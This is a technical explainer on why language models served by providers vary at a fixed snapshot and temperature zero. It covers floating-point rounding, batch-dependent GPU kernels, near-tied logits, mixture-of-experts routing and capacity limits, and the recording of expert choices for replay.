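# Why served language models give varying outputs at a fixed snapshot and temperature zero

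## What a fixed snapshot and temperature zero do and do not fix

Nondeterminism in language model inference means that a model returns different texts when a user sends it the same prompt more than once. Most people use a large language model by sending requests to a provider's servers, where the model generates text one piece at a time. Some of the variation is intended, because at each step the software normally picks the next piece at random, favoring candidates that the model scores higher. Many services let users turn off this random choice by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the highest-scoring candidate. Users can also request a particular snapshot, which is a fixed set of weights (the numbers that training produced) that the provider offers under one name. Even with both settings, the same prompt often produces different texts, although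 fixed weights and no random choice should produce only one.

OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), a tutorial since archived by the company, gives an early example. It shows five requests to the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 for a short news excerpt about a journey to Mars, all at temperature zero. Every response carried the same "system fingerprint", OpenAI's identifier for the weights, infrastructure and configuration behind an answer, yet there were four different texts. The second and fourth were identical. The fifth matched them up to the words "space travel" and ended there, while they continued for seven more words. The third diverged from them slightly earlier. The first diverged at the third word, "Rover" with a capital R, and continued with a headline and a longer article.

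That model is long out of date, but the warning still applies. Anthropic tells developers in its *Glossary* that identical inputs to its Claude models may produce different outputs even at temperature zero, both on its own service and through other companies' clouds.

### The path of a request

A router first sends the request to one of the provider's machines. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The Mars prompt came to 29 tokens, including a one-line system instruction. In the next stage, called prefill, the server runs the model over the prompt in one pass or a few large chunks. Each attention layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to set how much weight each earlier token gets, then averages the values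 with those weights. A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that point, so they stay valid as the text grows. The server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid computing them again.

At the last position of the prompt the network produces a vector $h$. A final matrix turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary, $z = Wh + b$, and these scores are the logits. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, work through a toy case of a customer-support assistant with four candidate next tokens: look up the order, escalate, ask for clarification, deny. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, with the temperature $T$ as a divisor:

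$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At $T = 0.5$ the first rises to 0.869. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the software usually treats this setting as a special case and picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. An outsider cannot check that a commercial provider does this.

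The server appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on only the new token, using the KV cache instead of reprocessing the earlier text. This stage, called decode, repeats until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its length limit.

Decoding one request uses very little of the capacity of a GPU, the kind of chip that does the arithmetic, so servers process many requests together in a batch. With continuous batching, requests can join or leave the batch at every token, so its size varies with the load. An answer of 81 tokens, the length of the second Mars text, needs roughly 81 passes, and the batch size can change from one pass to the next.

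Batch size matters because GPUs round as they add, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The logits for the same text can then differ in their last digits from one batch to another. This would not change the token chosen in the toy case, where the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is 1.15, far larger than any rounding difference. But a long answer has many positions, and at some of them the top two candidates are nearly tied. A rounding difference there can change which token is chosen, and from that divergence point on the model continues a different text.

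*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a clear example of outputs varying at temperature zero. The company asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

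### What the user's settings control

Naming a snapshot fixes the weights, but not all of the software that serves the model. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. This applies to newer IDs without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, as well as to the older dated ones. Some undated names for earlier models are only aliases for the most recent snapshot, so a rerun under an alias may use different weights. According to the same page, the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each token, can all change while the ID stays the same. Anthropic names an infrastructure update as the most likely cause if a stable model begins to behave differently.

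Temperature zero only removes the random draw, and many recent models no longer accept it. Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets a non-default temperature, and Real Python, a programming tutorial site, reports that the company rejects any value but 1.0 on all models released after Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, according to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum; GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort set to "none" is an exception. Temperature zero is therefore mainly an option for open-weight models and some older or non-reasoning commercial ones.

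When software picks a token at random, a seed can make the draw repeatable. The random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that always produces the same series of numbers from the same starting value, called the seed. To pick a token, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into consecutive segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a number $u$ and selects the token whose segment contains it. In the toy case, the first token covers 0 to 0.637 and the second covers 0.637 to 0.839, so $u = 0.70$ selects the second.

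The seed fixes $u$ but not the boundaries, which come from the logits. If $u$ is 0.6371 and the first probability moves from 0.6370 in one batch to 0.6372 in another, the same seed selects a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such shifts across several GPU types and batch sizes, and found them negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where other tokens are also plausible. At temperature zero, there is no random draw for a seed to control. OpenAI set the seed to 123 in the Mars example, but it had no effect if the servers decoded greedily.

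Providers document these limits. Cohere, which sells access to its own models, presents a seed as a way to get the same tokens in consecutive requests, but cautions that later updates may invalidate it. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that there was "a small chance" of outputs differing even when the seed, parameters and fingerprint all match, though its own demonstration of the feature gave four different texts in five calls. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its cloud, calls some variability under those conditions "not uncommon". OpenAI's current reference for the same interface, *Create chat completion*, marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. This matters for anyone who reruns old work, because the fingerprint was the only signal in a response that the serving stack had changed. None of the three settings fixes the serving stack, which is everything between the weights and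 the user: the GPUs, the programs that run on them, the scheduler that forms the batches, the number format and the routing.

### Four meanings of "deterministic"

Engineers and users often disagree about whether a service is deterministic because they have different properties in mind. Some notation helps. Write the answer to a request as

$$y = F(x, B, v)$$

where $x$ is the request with all its settings, $B$ is whatever else the server processes alongside it at each pass, and $v$ is the hardware and software. The weights stay the same throughout.

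| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | The same $x$, $B$ and $v$ always give the same $y$ |
| Batch invariance | $F(x, B, v) = F(x, B', v)$ for any two batches $B$ and $B'$ |
| Identity across hardware and software versions | $F(x, B, v) = F(x, B, v')$ for any two setups $v$ and $v'$ |
| Identity as one user sees it | The same $x$ gives the same $y$ whenever the user sends it, under whatever $B$ and $v$ the server has at that moment |

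Run-to-run determinism is common. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same bits each time. It argues that a language model's whole forward pass, the computation from tokens to logits, is normally deterministic in the same way. Batch invariance is rare unless engineers build for it. Getting the same result across different hardware and software is rarer still. The company notes that a different GPU or a different version of PyTorch, the software library it used, may return a different value, though each setup will return its own value consistently.

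Suppose Ana and Ben use a single-machine server. In the morning, Ana sends a prompt while the server has no other work. At some position the two leading logits are 14.0002 for "Queens" and 14.0001 for "New", so the answer continues with "Queens". At noon she sends the same prompt, but Ben's request is now in the batch. The GPU adds in a different order, the logits become 14.0001 and 14.0002, and Ana reads "New York City". (The numbers are invented.) That evening an engineer replays the day's log with every request in the same batch as before and reproduces both of Ana's answers bit for bit. The engineer correctly concludes that the server is deterministic from run to run, but Ana is also right to conclude that it is not deterministic for her, because Ben's request was never part of her input and she cannot hold it constant.

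Ben's request affected Ana's answer only by changing the shape of the computation. Nothing he wrote leaked into her answer. Thinking Machines Lab thinks nearly all commercial endpoints look nondeterministic from outside mainly because the batch size varies with load and the arithmetic depends on the batch size. Hydari and Iqbal give the same explanation, as does *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), but both cite the Thinking Machines post for it, so they add little independent support.

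Anyone who runs the server can easily test for batch invariance. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, includes a test that generates 32 prompts and runs each one first alone and then in a batch of 32. The test uses temperature 0.6 and seed 42, and it passes only if both runs produce the same tokens with exactly the same log probabilities. *CoRun* (2026), which describes a method for deterministic serving, reports that all 32 prompts passed on each of three models. So when the arithmetic is repeatable, seeded sampling is too. The test stops after 8 tokens per prompt, far fewer than the 102 that the Feynman answers had in common, though comparing log probabilities catches differences too small to change a word. A pass also covers only one setup. A provider that has several kinds of GPU, or that updates its software between Monday and Friday, could pass the test on every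 machine and still give Ana two different answers.

### Exact rerun and statistical replication

One way to check a published output is to attempt an exact rerun, which should give the same tokens from the same input. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction when this must succeed. If two copies of a model have the same text so far, the same logits and the same random draw, they choose the same next token, so they again have the same text and the argument repeats. Exact reruns are therefore possible even with random sampling. Their tutorial includes a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small early model, on a CPU and gives both the same seed at temperature 0.8. With matching software versions, the two should agree on all 40 tokens. On a shared service, the premise of equal logits fails.

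The other aim is statistical replication, which means obtaining a rate of some behaviour that is compatible with the published rate. This requires running the system many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs, though the individual texts may all differ. Hydari and Iqbal recommend measuring this way whenever a deployed system is expected to vary. They add that if the system uses tools, a repeat is the same experiment only if the files, web pages and databases it consults are also frozen or replayed.

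The distinction matters most for rare behaviours, such as a deceptive answer that appears in a few runs per thousand. The Feynman test is a harmless example. If a researcher had published one of the 8 answers with "New York City", a colleague who sent the same prompt to the same server under similar load would have missed it more than 99 times in 100, even though the original report was accurate. A failed exact rerun is therefore weak evidence against a rare finding. The 0.8 percent rate also differs from the probability that the model gave to those words. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so the two candidates must have been almost level for both to appear, and random sampling at temperature 1 would probably have produced "New York City" about as often as "Queens". At temperature zero, the rate of the rarer text depends on rounding and other people's traffic as well as on the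 weights, so two rates are hard to compare unless both reports state the temperature and how the model was served.

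## How batch size changes the arithmetic and then the text

The rounding that makes an answer depend on the batch comes from floating-point form, which GPUs use to store numbers. Like scientific notation, it keeps a fixed number of significant digits, called the mantissa, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. It can represent both tiny and huge values, but the hardware has to round most sums to fit the available digits.

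### Why the order of a sum matters

Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits and has to add 123, 0.4 and 0.4. The exact total is 123.8. If it starts from the left, 123 + 0.4 is 123.4, which rounds to 123, and the other 0.4 then disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, they survive:

$$(123 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 123 \qquad\qquad 123 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 124$$

Floating-point addition is not associative, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. Adding more terms increases the number of possible totals. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different results.

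Real GPUs use binary digits, and three formats matter here. A format with more mantissa bits can represent numbers that are closer together.

| Format | Mantissa bits | Spacing of numbers between 1 and 2 | Spacing between 8 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.0625 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0078 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000095 |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, half as many as FP32. BF16 gives more of its bits to the exponent than FP16 does, so it covers a wider range but rounds more coarsely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how number formats affect reproducibility, gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If either small number is added to 1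 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when the other is added, so the total stays at 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

### The thread-order explanation

None of this explains why the order would change from one request to the next. An older explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and a thread may finish early in one run and late in the next, so the same computation can give different results at random. Yuan and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that parallel operations can give different results depending on execution order, and described the order of a sum as "determined by thread scheduling". Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab quoted the passage three months later and disputed it. *Beyond Reproducibility* still listed thread scheduling among the causes in January 2026, although it also treats batch size as the factor that produces variation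 on a single GPU.

He accepts that such races can happen. Suppose 100 cores, the GPU's independent processing units, each hold one number and must add it to a shared total. If they use an operation called an atomic add, the hardware guarantees that every number is included, but the order depends on which cores finish first. He objects that a language model's forward pass normally contains no atomic adds, because there are usually enough separate sums for each core to compute a whole one. When several cores must share one sum, the kernel (the program that carries out the operation) can split 100 numbers into five groups of 20, total the groups in parallel and then combine the five subtotals in a fixed order. This is almost as fast. Some training operations still use atomic adds, but generating text does not need them.

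Of the two explanations, only a race between threads predicts that repeating a computation with nothing changed will sometimes give a different result. He's test multiplied the same 2,048 by 2,048 BF16 matrices 1,000 times and got identical results, which is evidence against a race, though one multiplication is a tiny part of a model. Later experiments repeated the test with whole models. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026), a study from Intel, ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B twice on each of 60 prompts, with up to 128 new tokens per answer, and every pair of answers matched. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) ran each test sequence twice on its own before putting it in a batch, and found no changed token in any valid run.

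These controls are limited. Sixty matching prompts are still compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to 6 percent, and both teams worked mainly with small models on single GPUs. But changing the shape of the computation changed the text far more often than repeating it unchanged. When Khan and R processed prompts in batches of four, 69 percent of 150 answers changed. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the other prompts in the batch, because they had to pad the shorter prompts to equal length, and padding without batching changed 68 percent of answers.

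The measurements by Yuan and colleagues hold whether or not their explanation is correct. They deliberately changed the batch size and the number and type of GPUs, each of which can change the order of additions without any race between threads.

### From server load to a different sum

In He's explanation, the number of requests on the server determines the batch size, which determines the shape of the matrices in each pass. The software uses that shape to choose how to divide each reduction (an operation, such as a sum, that combines many numbers into one) among the cores. That division determines which numbers the cores add first, and therefore how the result rounds. Once the batch size is set, every later step is deterministic. The explanation applies equally to servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips.

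A short script demonstrates the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplying 2,048 rows, starting with that same row, by the same matrix and comparing the two results for the shared row. Mathematically they are equal, but on the GPU they differed by as much as 1,669. Horace He expects the same difference every time the script runs on that setup. The difference is this large because the inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000, and products of up to a million mostly cancel, which leaves an unusually large share of rounding error. Differences inside a model are much smaller.

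Operations that treat each number separately generally give the same result at any batch size, because they don't add numbers together. In a language model, normalization, matrix multiplication and attention are the three kinds of operation whose results can depend on batch size.

The usual normalization, RMSNorm, rescales the vector that represents each token so that its entries have a standard size. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and learned weights $w$, it computes

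$$y_i = \frac{x_i\, w_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

The sum of squares is the reduction. If the batch has at least as many vectors as the GPU has cores, each core can add up a whole vector. A still larger batch gives each core several vectors, but the order of addition within each vector stays the same. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each vector among several cores. Suppose the squares are 123, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, again with three-digit arithmetic. One core adding from left to right gets 123. Two cores that each add half the squares get 123 and 0.8, which add up to 124 after rounding.

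Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each output number is a long sum of products. A kernel normally divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes all of its sums. A 1,024 by 1,024 output has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy. The kernel can then split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results, a technique called split-K because K usually denotes the length of the sum. During text generation, each request normally contributes one row to the output per pass, so the batch size affects whether splitting is worthwhile.

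Batch size can also change the rounding without split-K. GPUs have circuits called tensor cores that multiply blocks of numbers in one instruction. These instructions come in several sizes, and each size may add numbers in a different internal order. An instruction built for 256 rows would waste most of its work on a batch of 32, so the software may switch to a smaller one. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores. A technique called stream-k divides the sums differently for different tiles, so a request's result can also depend on its position within the batch.

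Attention sums over the entries of each key when it compares the key with the new token's query vector, and over the whole text when it averages the values. When each request has only one new token, using one core per sum would leave much of the GPU idle, so kernels split the stored keys and values among cores, a method called split-KV. For example, each core handles 250 of 1,000 stored tokens if there are four cores, or 500 if there are two. FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels, uses the largest pieces that still keep every core busy, so the number of other requests can determine where one request's sums are split.

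How the engine divides up a single request can also affect rounding. With chunked prefill, the server reads a long prompt in several pieces so that other requests do not have to wait, and the size of the pieces can depend on the traffic. With prefix caching, it reuses the stored keys and values of an earlier request that began with the same text. Thinking Machines Lab describes a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored and new tokens separately. With 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, so the sums are grouped differently. On such an engine, a user who sends the same prompt twice could get different rounding even if nobody else is using the server, because the first request filled the cache.

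Kernel libraries have a limited number of ways to do each operation, so the effect of batch size changes in steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical statistics with batches of 16, 32 and 64, and the typical size of the rounding differences varied by only 3 percent between batches of 2 and 64. Khan and R varied the number of tokens from one text that the model processes in a single pass. Passes of two and three tokens gave the same logits as each other, as did passes of four, five and six, but no pass of more than one token matched the one-token pass at any of 2,459 positions.

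A larger batch does not necessarily disturb the output more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight copies, the answer diverged from the solo answer at token 58. Batches of 32 and 128 copies, and a mixed batch of 128 requests, gave the same answer as the prompt alone. One prompt cannot show how often this happens, but the result shows why measurements at different batch sizes may disagree.

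Some shapes also give matching results by accident. On one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no rounding differences at a sequence length of 512 tokens with batches of 8, 16 or 32. At 384 tokens, more than half of the positions changed in the two smaller batches and none in the largest. Someone who tested only the 512-token case would wrongly conclude that the server was batch-invariant. The same operations on Apple's GPU software gave identical bits at the shapes where results had differed on NVIDIA's. The dependence on batch size is therefore a design choice, and engineers can remove it by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size, with some loss of speed.

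### When a rounding difference changes a token

Most rounding differences have no effect on the text. Let $a$ be the leading token in one run and $b$ a rival, with logits $z_a$ and $z_b$, and let $z'_a$ and $z'_b$ be their logits in a second run on the same text. The rival overtakes the leader when

$$(z'_b - z_b) - (z'_a - z_a) > z_a - z_b$$

The right side is the margin if $b$ was in second place. The left side is the change in the difference between the two logits, so a shift that raises both by the same amount has no effect. If no logit moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the left side cannot exceed $2\varepsilon$, and the top token stays the same wherever the margin is larger than that. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses this bound as a starting point for deciding which tokens an engine should check.

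A pair of runs from Yuan and colleagues shows a token flip in BF16. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, so the model wrote "know". In another answer to the same question, "know" had 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent, so it wrote "have". The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{49.75}{43.91} \approx 0.125 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{46.64}{46.65} \approx -0.0002$$

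The score difference changed by about 0.125, just enough to reverse the order. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit could have caused the reversal. However, the probabilities alone do not determine how large the logits were.

Coarse formats also produce exact ties. In the example of Ana and Ben, the scores 14.0002 and 14.0001 would both become 14 in BF16. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the small model TinyLlama's answers to 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and FP16. The answers diverged on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point examined. The median margin there was about 0.00001, against 5.9 at matched points in answers that agreed. The error accumulated through the model's 22 layers did not distinguish the two groups. The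 comparison changed the number format but not the batch, so it supports the margin condition but does not measure the effect of batching.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a small FP16 model's outputs at batch sizes 1 and 32 across 32,640 token positions. The chosen token changed at 62 positions, all of which had a margin below 0.05 between the top two tokens. Only 4.3 percent of positions had a margin that small, and fewer than one in twenty of those changed.

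Repeating the comparison in all three formats on one GPU gave 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The typical change in the margin was about eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected, since BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits and $2^3 = 8$. Steps in FP32 are $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ times finer than in FP16, but the typical change was only about 870 times smaller. In FP32 the accumulated error spreads over many steps, whereas in the 16-bit formats about half of the changes rounded to zero.

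Near-ties explain some flips better than others. In four of the five models Chu and colleagues examined, the token that replaced the original was always among the three highest-scoring candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about 10 percent of the replacements ranked below fiftieth, which is hard to explain by a small error in the last digit.

### Why longer answers diverge more often

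Every new token is another chance for a flip. Let $q_t$ be the chance that two runs choose different tokens at position $t$, given that their texts have been identical up to that point. The texts are still identical after $n$ tokens only if the runs agree at every position, so the chances of agreement multiply. The chance that the texts have diverged by token $n$ is

$$P(n) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1 - q_t)$$

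The positions do not have to be independent, because each $q_t$ is conditional on the runs having agreed so far. "Chance" here refers to variation in the prompts and batches a server handles. For one prompt and two known batches, the outcome is fixed.

The table below shows the result for a short and a long answer. The rates are assumed and are the same at every position, so the formula becomes $1-(1-q)^n$.

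| Assumed chance of a flip per token | Short answer, 50 tokens | Long answer, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 22% | more than 99.9% |

The higher rate is realistic for some setups. Chu and colleagues measured flips at 0.3 to 1.3 percent of positions before the first difference, on five models and three sets of mathematics and programming problems. The lower rate represents a system ten times as stable, and most long answers would still diverge at that rate.

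Khan and R provide a rough check on the formula. They tested speculative decoding, in which the engine guesses several tokens ahead and the model verifies the guesses in one pass. Of 150 answers, 32 percent had diverged from ordinary one-token-at-a-time decoding by token 64, and 60 percent by token 128. A constant rate that fits the first figure, about 0.6 percent per token, predicts 54 percent by token 128, which is somewhat below the observed 60 percent but within its 95 percent interval of 52 to 67.5 percent.

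A constant rate is still a simplification. At most positions the top token leads by a wide margin and has almost no chance of flipping, so most flips happen at a few positions. The answers about Feynman shared a long identical opening, yet by token 1,000 there were 80 different texts. Prompts also differ in how sensitive they are. The sensitive ones diverge early and the rest are more stable, so long answers will diverge less often than an average rate suggests.

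Longer answers diverge more often mainly because they contain more near-ties. Yuan and colleagues gave another reason, that small errors accumulate as the model generates text, but Chu and colleagues found evidence against a steady build-up. They compared the stored keys and values of a request in a batch with those from a run whose arithmetic did not depend on the batch. In all five models, the slight difference between them stayed about the same size up to the first changed token. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in the keys then jumped to 41 times its earlier level.

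Rounding explains little of the jump, because by then the two runs are continuing different texts and would differ even with exact arithmetic. For the same reason, *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), which gives a formal condition for two greedy runs to agree, ends its comparison at the first difference. After that point, the wording may change only slightly, or one answer may become much longer than the other. In the TinyLlama comparison by Du and colleagues, 24 of the 59 diverging pairs had different lengths, and the largest gap was 236 tokens.

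## Other sources: expert routing, quantization, hardware and software changes

In an ordinary model, called a dense model, every token passes through the same weights. Many of the largest models instead use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which gives the batch further ways to affect an answer. In some layers, an MoE model has many parallel networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026), which describes portable software for this step, defines the layer roughly as

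$$s = \text{softmax}(W_r x) \qquad\qquad y = \sum_{e\, \in\, \text{top-}k(s)} s_e \, F_e(x)$$

The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert and keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The output $y$ is the sum of those experts' outputs $F_e(x)$, weighted by their scores.

Each expert processes all the tokens it receives in one matrix multiplication, so the shape of that multiplication depends on how many tokens in the batch are routed to that expert. If Ben's tokens are routed to the same expert as Ana's, the software may add up the numbers for her request in a different order. The topic of other people's requests can therefore affect rounding in an MoE model, even when the number of requests stays the same.

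### Competition for room in an expert

Some MoE designs limit how many tokens an expert can process in one pass. Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, set this capacity for their image models at

$$B = \text{round}\left(\frac{k \times C \times \text{tokens in the batch}}{E}\right)$$

where $E$ is the number of experts and $C$ is a capacity ratio that the engineers choose. At $C = 1$ there is just enough room if the tokens spread evenly over the experts. They rarely do, so the team added a little slack and trained with $C = 1.05$. When an expert is full, surplus tokens skip it. Such a token does not disappear, because the model adds each layer's input to its output, and the token's vector continues to the next layer without that expert's contribution.

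*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) gives a small example of one request displacing another. Suppose a model has two experts, sends each token to one of them ($k = 1$) and uses $C = 1$. Ana's and Ben's requests have two tokens each, and the router prefers expert 1 for both of Ana's tokens. The software fills the experts in the order tokens appear in the batch.

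| Batch | Capacity of each expert | Ana's tokens that expert 1 processes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 1 | 1 |
| Ben first, his tokens prefer expert 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben first, his tokens prefer expert 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana first, Ben's tokens prefer expert 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ana's result depends on whether Ben is there, what he wrote and who comes first. Rounding plays no part, so a computer with perfect arithmetic would produce the same table. Ben can affect Ana's result even when she comes first. If each token goes to two experts, the software assigns all first choices before any second choices, so Ben's first choices can fill the expert that was Ana's second choice.

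The limit has no effect once $C$ reaches $E/k$, because every expert then has room for the whole batch. For Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model that sends each token to two of the eight experts in a layer, that happens at $C = 4$. Its default implementation sets no limit, according to Hayes and his coauthors.

Most open MoE models now run without dropping tokens. In *Capacity-Aware Inference*, He, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe this "dropless" inference as common practice but object to the delays it causes. In the open model OLMoE, the busiest expert received more than seven times the average load, so the GPUs holding the other experts had to wait. They propose restoring capacity limits, and report that this made OLMoE's expert layers 30 percent faster with a 0.9 percent loss in performance. DeepSeek-V3, another open-weight model, handles the imbalance by placing copies of busy experts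 on several devices.

If an engine adopted such limits, its answers would again depend on the batch, and how much would depend on how it chose which tokens to drop. If it drops the latest arrivals, shuffling the batch changes which tokens lose their expert. If it drops the tokens with the lowest router scores, order no longer matters, but Ana's token can still be dropped because one of Ben's scores higher.

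### Near-ties between experts

Rounding can change a token's experts even when every expert has unlimited room. Suppose the router keeps two experts and gives scores of 0.4000 to expert 2, 0.2001 to expert 7 and 0.2000 to expert 5. If different rounding in another batch swaps the last two scores, expert 5 replaces expert 7. The two experts have different weights, so the layer's output can change much more than the scores did. A dense layer doesn't select experts, and a tiny change in its input normally causes only a small change in its output. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training models after their initial pretraining, notes that these flips can occur independently at every layer and for every token.

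Expert flips depend on the margin, just as token flips do. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compared training runs that differed only in small numerical ways, such as how they divided work among devices. It paired routing decisions that had changed between runs with ones that had not. After eight training steps, the changed decision had the smaller margin in 97 to 100 percent of pairs. By step 128 the figure had fallen to about 60 percent because the weights had diverged. A served snapshot has fixed weights, so the step-eight result is the relevant one.

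In *LEGO-RL*, a study of how to train coding agents, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the choice of experts changes. They ran the same text through a serving engine and through their training software, with identical weights of the MoE model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The two programs chose the same top expert in 98.5 percent of cases, and the sets of chosen experts overlapped by 99.6 percent. The overlap is higher because two chosen experts can swap ranks without changing the set. A model with 40 MoE layers and eight experts per token in each layer makes 320 choices for every token, so a 0.4 percent difference would change more than one of them on average. Most of these differences do not change the next token. One engine running at two batch sizes may also produce fewer differences than these two programs did.

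A larger disturbance changes the choice of experts far more often. *Inference for Reasoning Models* compared a model in BF16 with a version compressed by AWQ, which stores the weights in fewer bits. The top expert changed in 31.0 percent of cases, and at least one of the chosen experts changed in 86.8 percent. AWQ did not change the router's weights, so the changes came from the altered vectors that reached it. The paper also found that answers from MoE models can vary with the batch, but that test did not record the chosen experts, so it could not confirm that routing was the cause.

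### Recording and replaying the choice of experts

Engineers first tackled expert flips because they disrupt reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce more answers like its highest-scoring ones. A fast serving engine usually generates the answers, while separate training software recomputes each token's probability and adjusts the weights. If the two send a token to different experts, the training software adjusts experts that did not produce the answer.

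*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes a remedy called Rollout Routing Replay (R3). The serving engine records which experts it used for every token, and the training software uses those experts instead of choosing again. An earlier method recorded the choices only when the training software first recomputed the answer, so it could not correct a disagreement with the serving engine. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) defines both methods and warns that fixing the experts may bias the training. Other teams have adopted replay, and *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which documents a small MoE model, calls it the most important MoE-specific change for keeping this kind of training stable.

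The routing record is fairly small. *Miles v0.1* gives its size as (tokens − 1) × layers × experts per token, stored as 32-bit integers. For 1,001 tokens, 48 layers and eight experts per token, that is 384,000 integers, or about 1.5 megabytes. SGLang, a widely used open-source serving engine, can return this record with the text.

Replay also gives an estimate of how much routing matters. In the LEGO-RL tests, the log probabilities from the serving engine and the training software differed by 0.0062 on average without replay and by 0.0025 with it. The choice of experts therefore accounted for about 60 percent of the difference, and ordinary numerical differences presumably account for most of the rest. Someone who publishes an unusual answer from an open MoE model could include the routing record, so that a colleague could send each token to the same experts on other hardware. That would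 bring the logits closer but would not guarantee the same tokens.

The method in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by running the whole model with integers, whose sums do not depend on the order of addition. The choice of experts then depends only on the weights and the input, so any machine can reproduce the routing record byte for byte without replay. The paper reports runs on two open MoE models, with 64 and 128 experts per layer.

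### The GPT-4 conjecture

For a time, a popular explanation for why OpenAI's GPT-4 varied at temperature zero was that tokens compete for room in its experts. The idea came from a remark in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023), a paper about image recognition that does not discuss GPT-4. The paper proposes a design that gives each expert weighted averages of all the tokens in an input. In listing the design's advantages, it notes that older designs with capacity limits often process tokens from several inputs as one group. The tokens then compete for room, so the output is deterministic for the batch as a whole but not for each input.

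A blogger writing as 152334H applied the remark to GPT-4, arguing that it was an MoE model and that batching caused its outputs to vary. Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), a summary of the post dated 4 August, reports as the main evidence that outputs varied substantially more across repeated calls to GPT-4, and possibly to some versions of GPT-3.5, than across calls to OpenAI's other models. OpenAI never confirmed the explanation.

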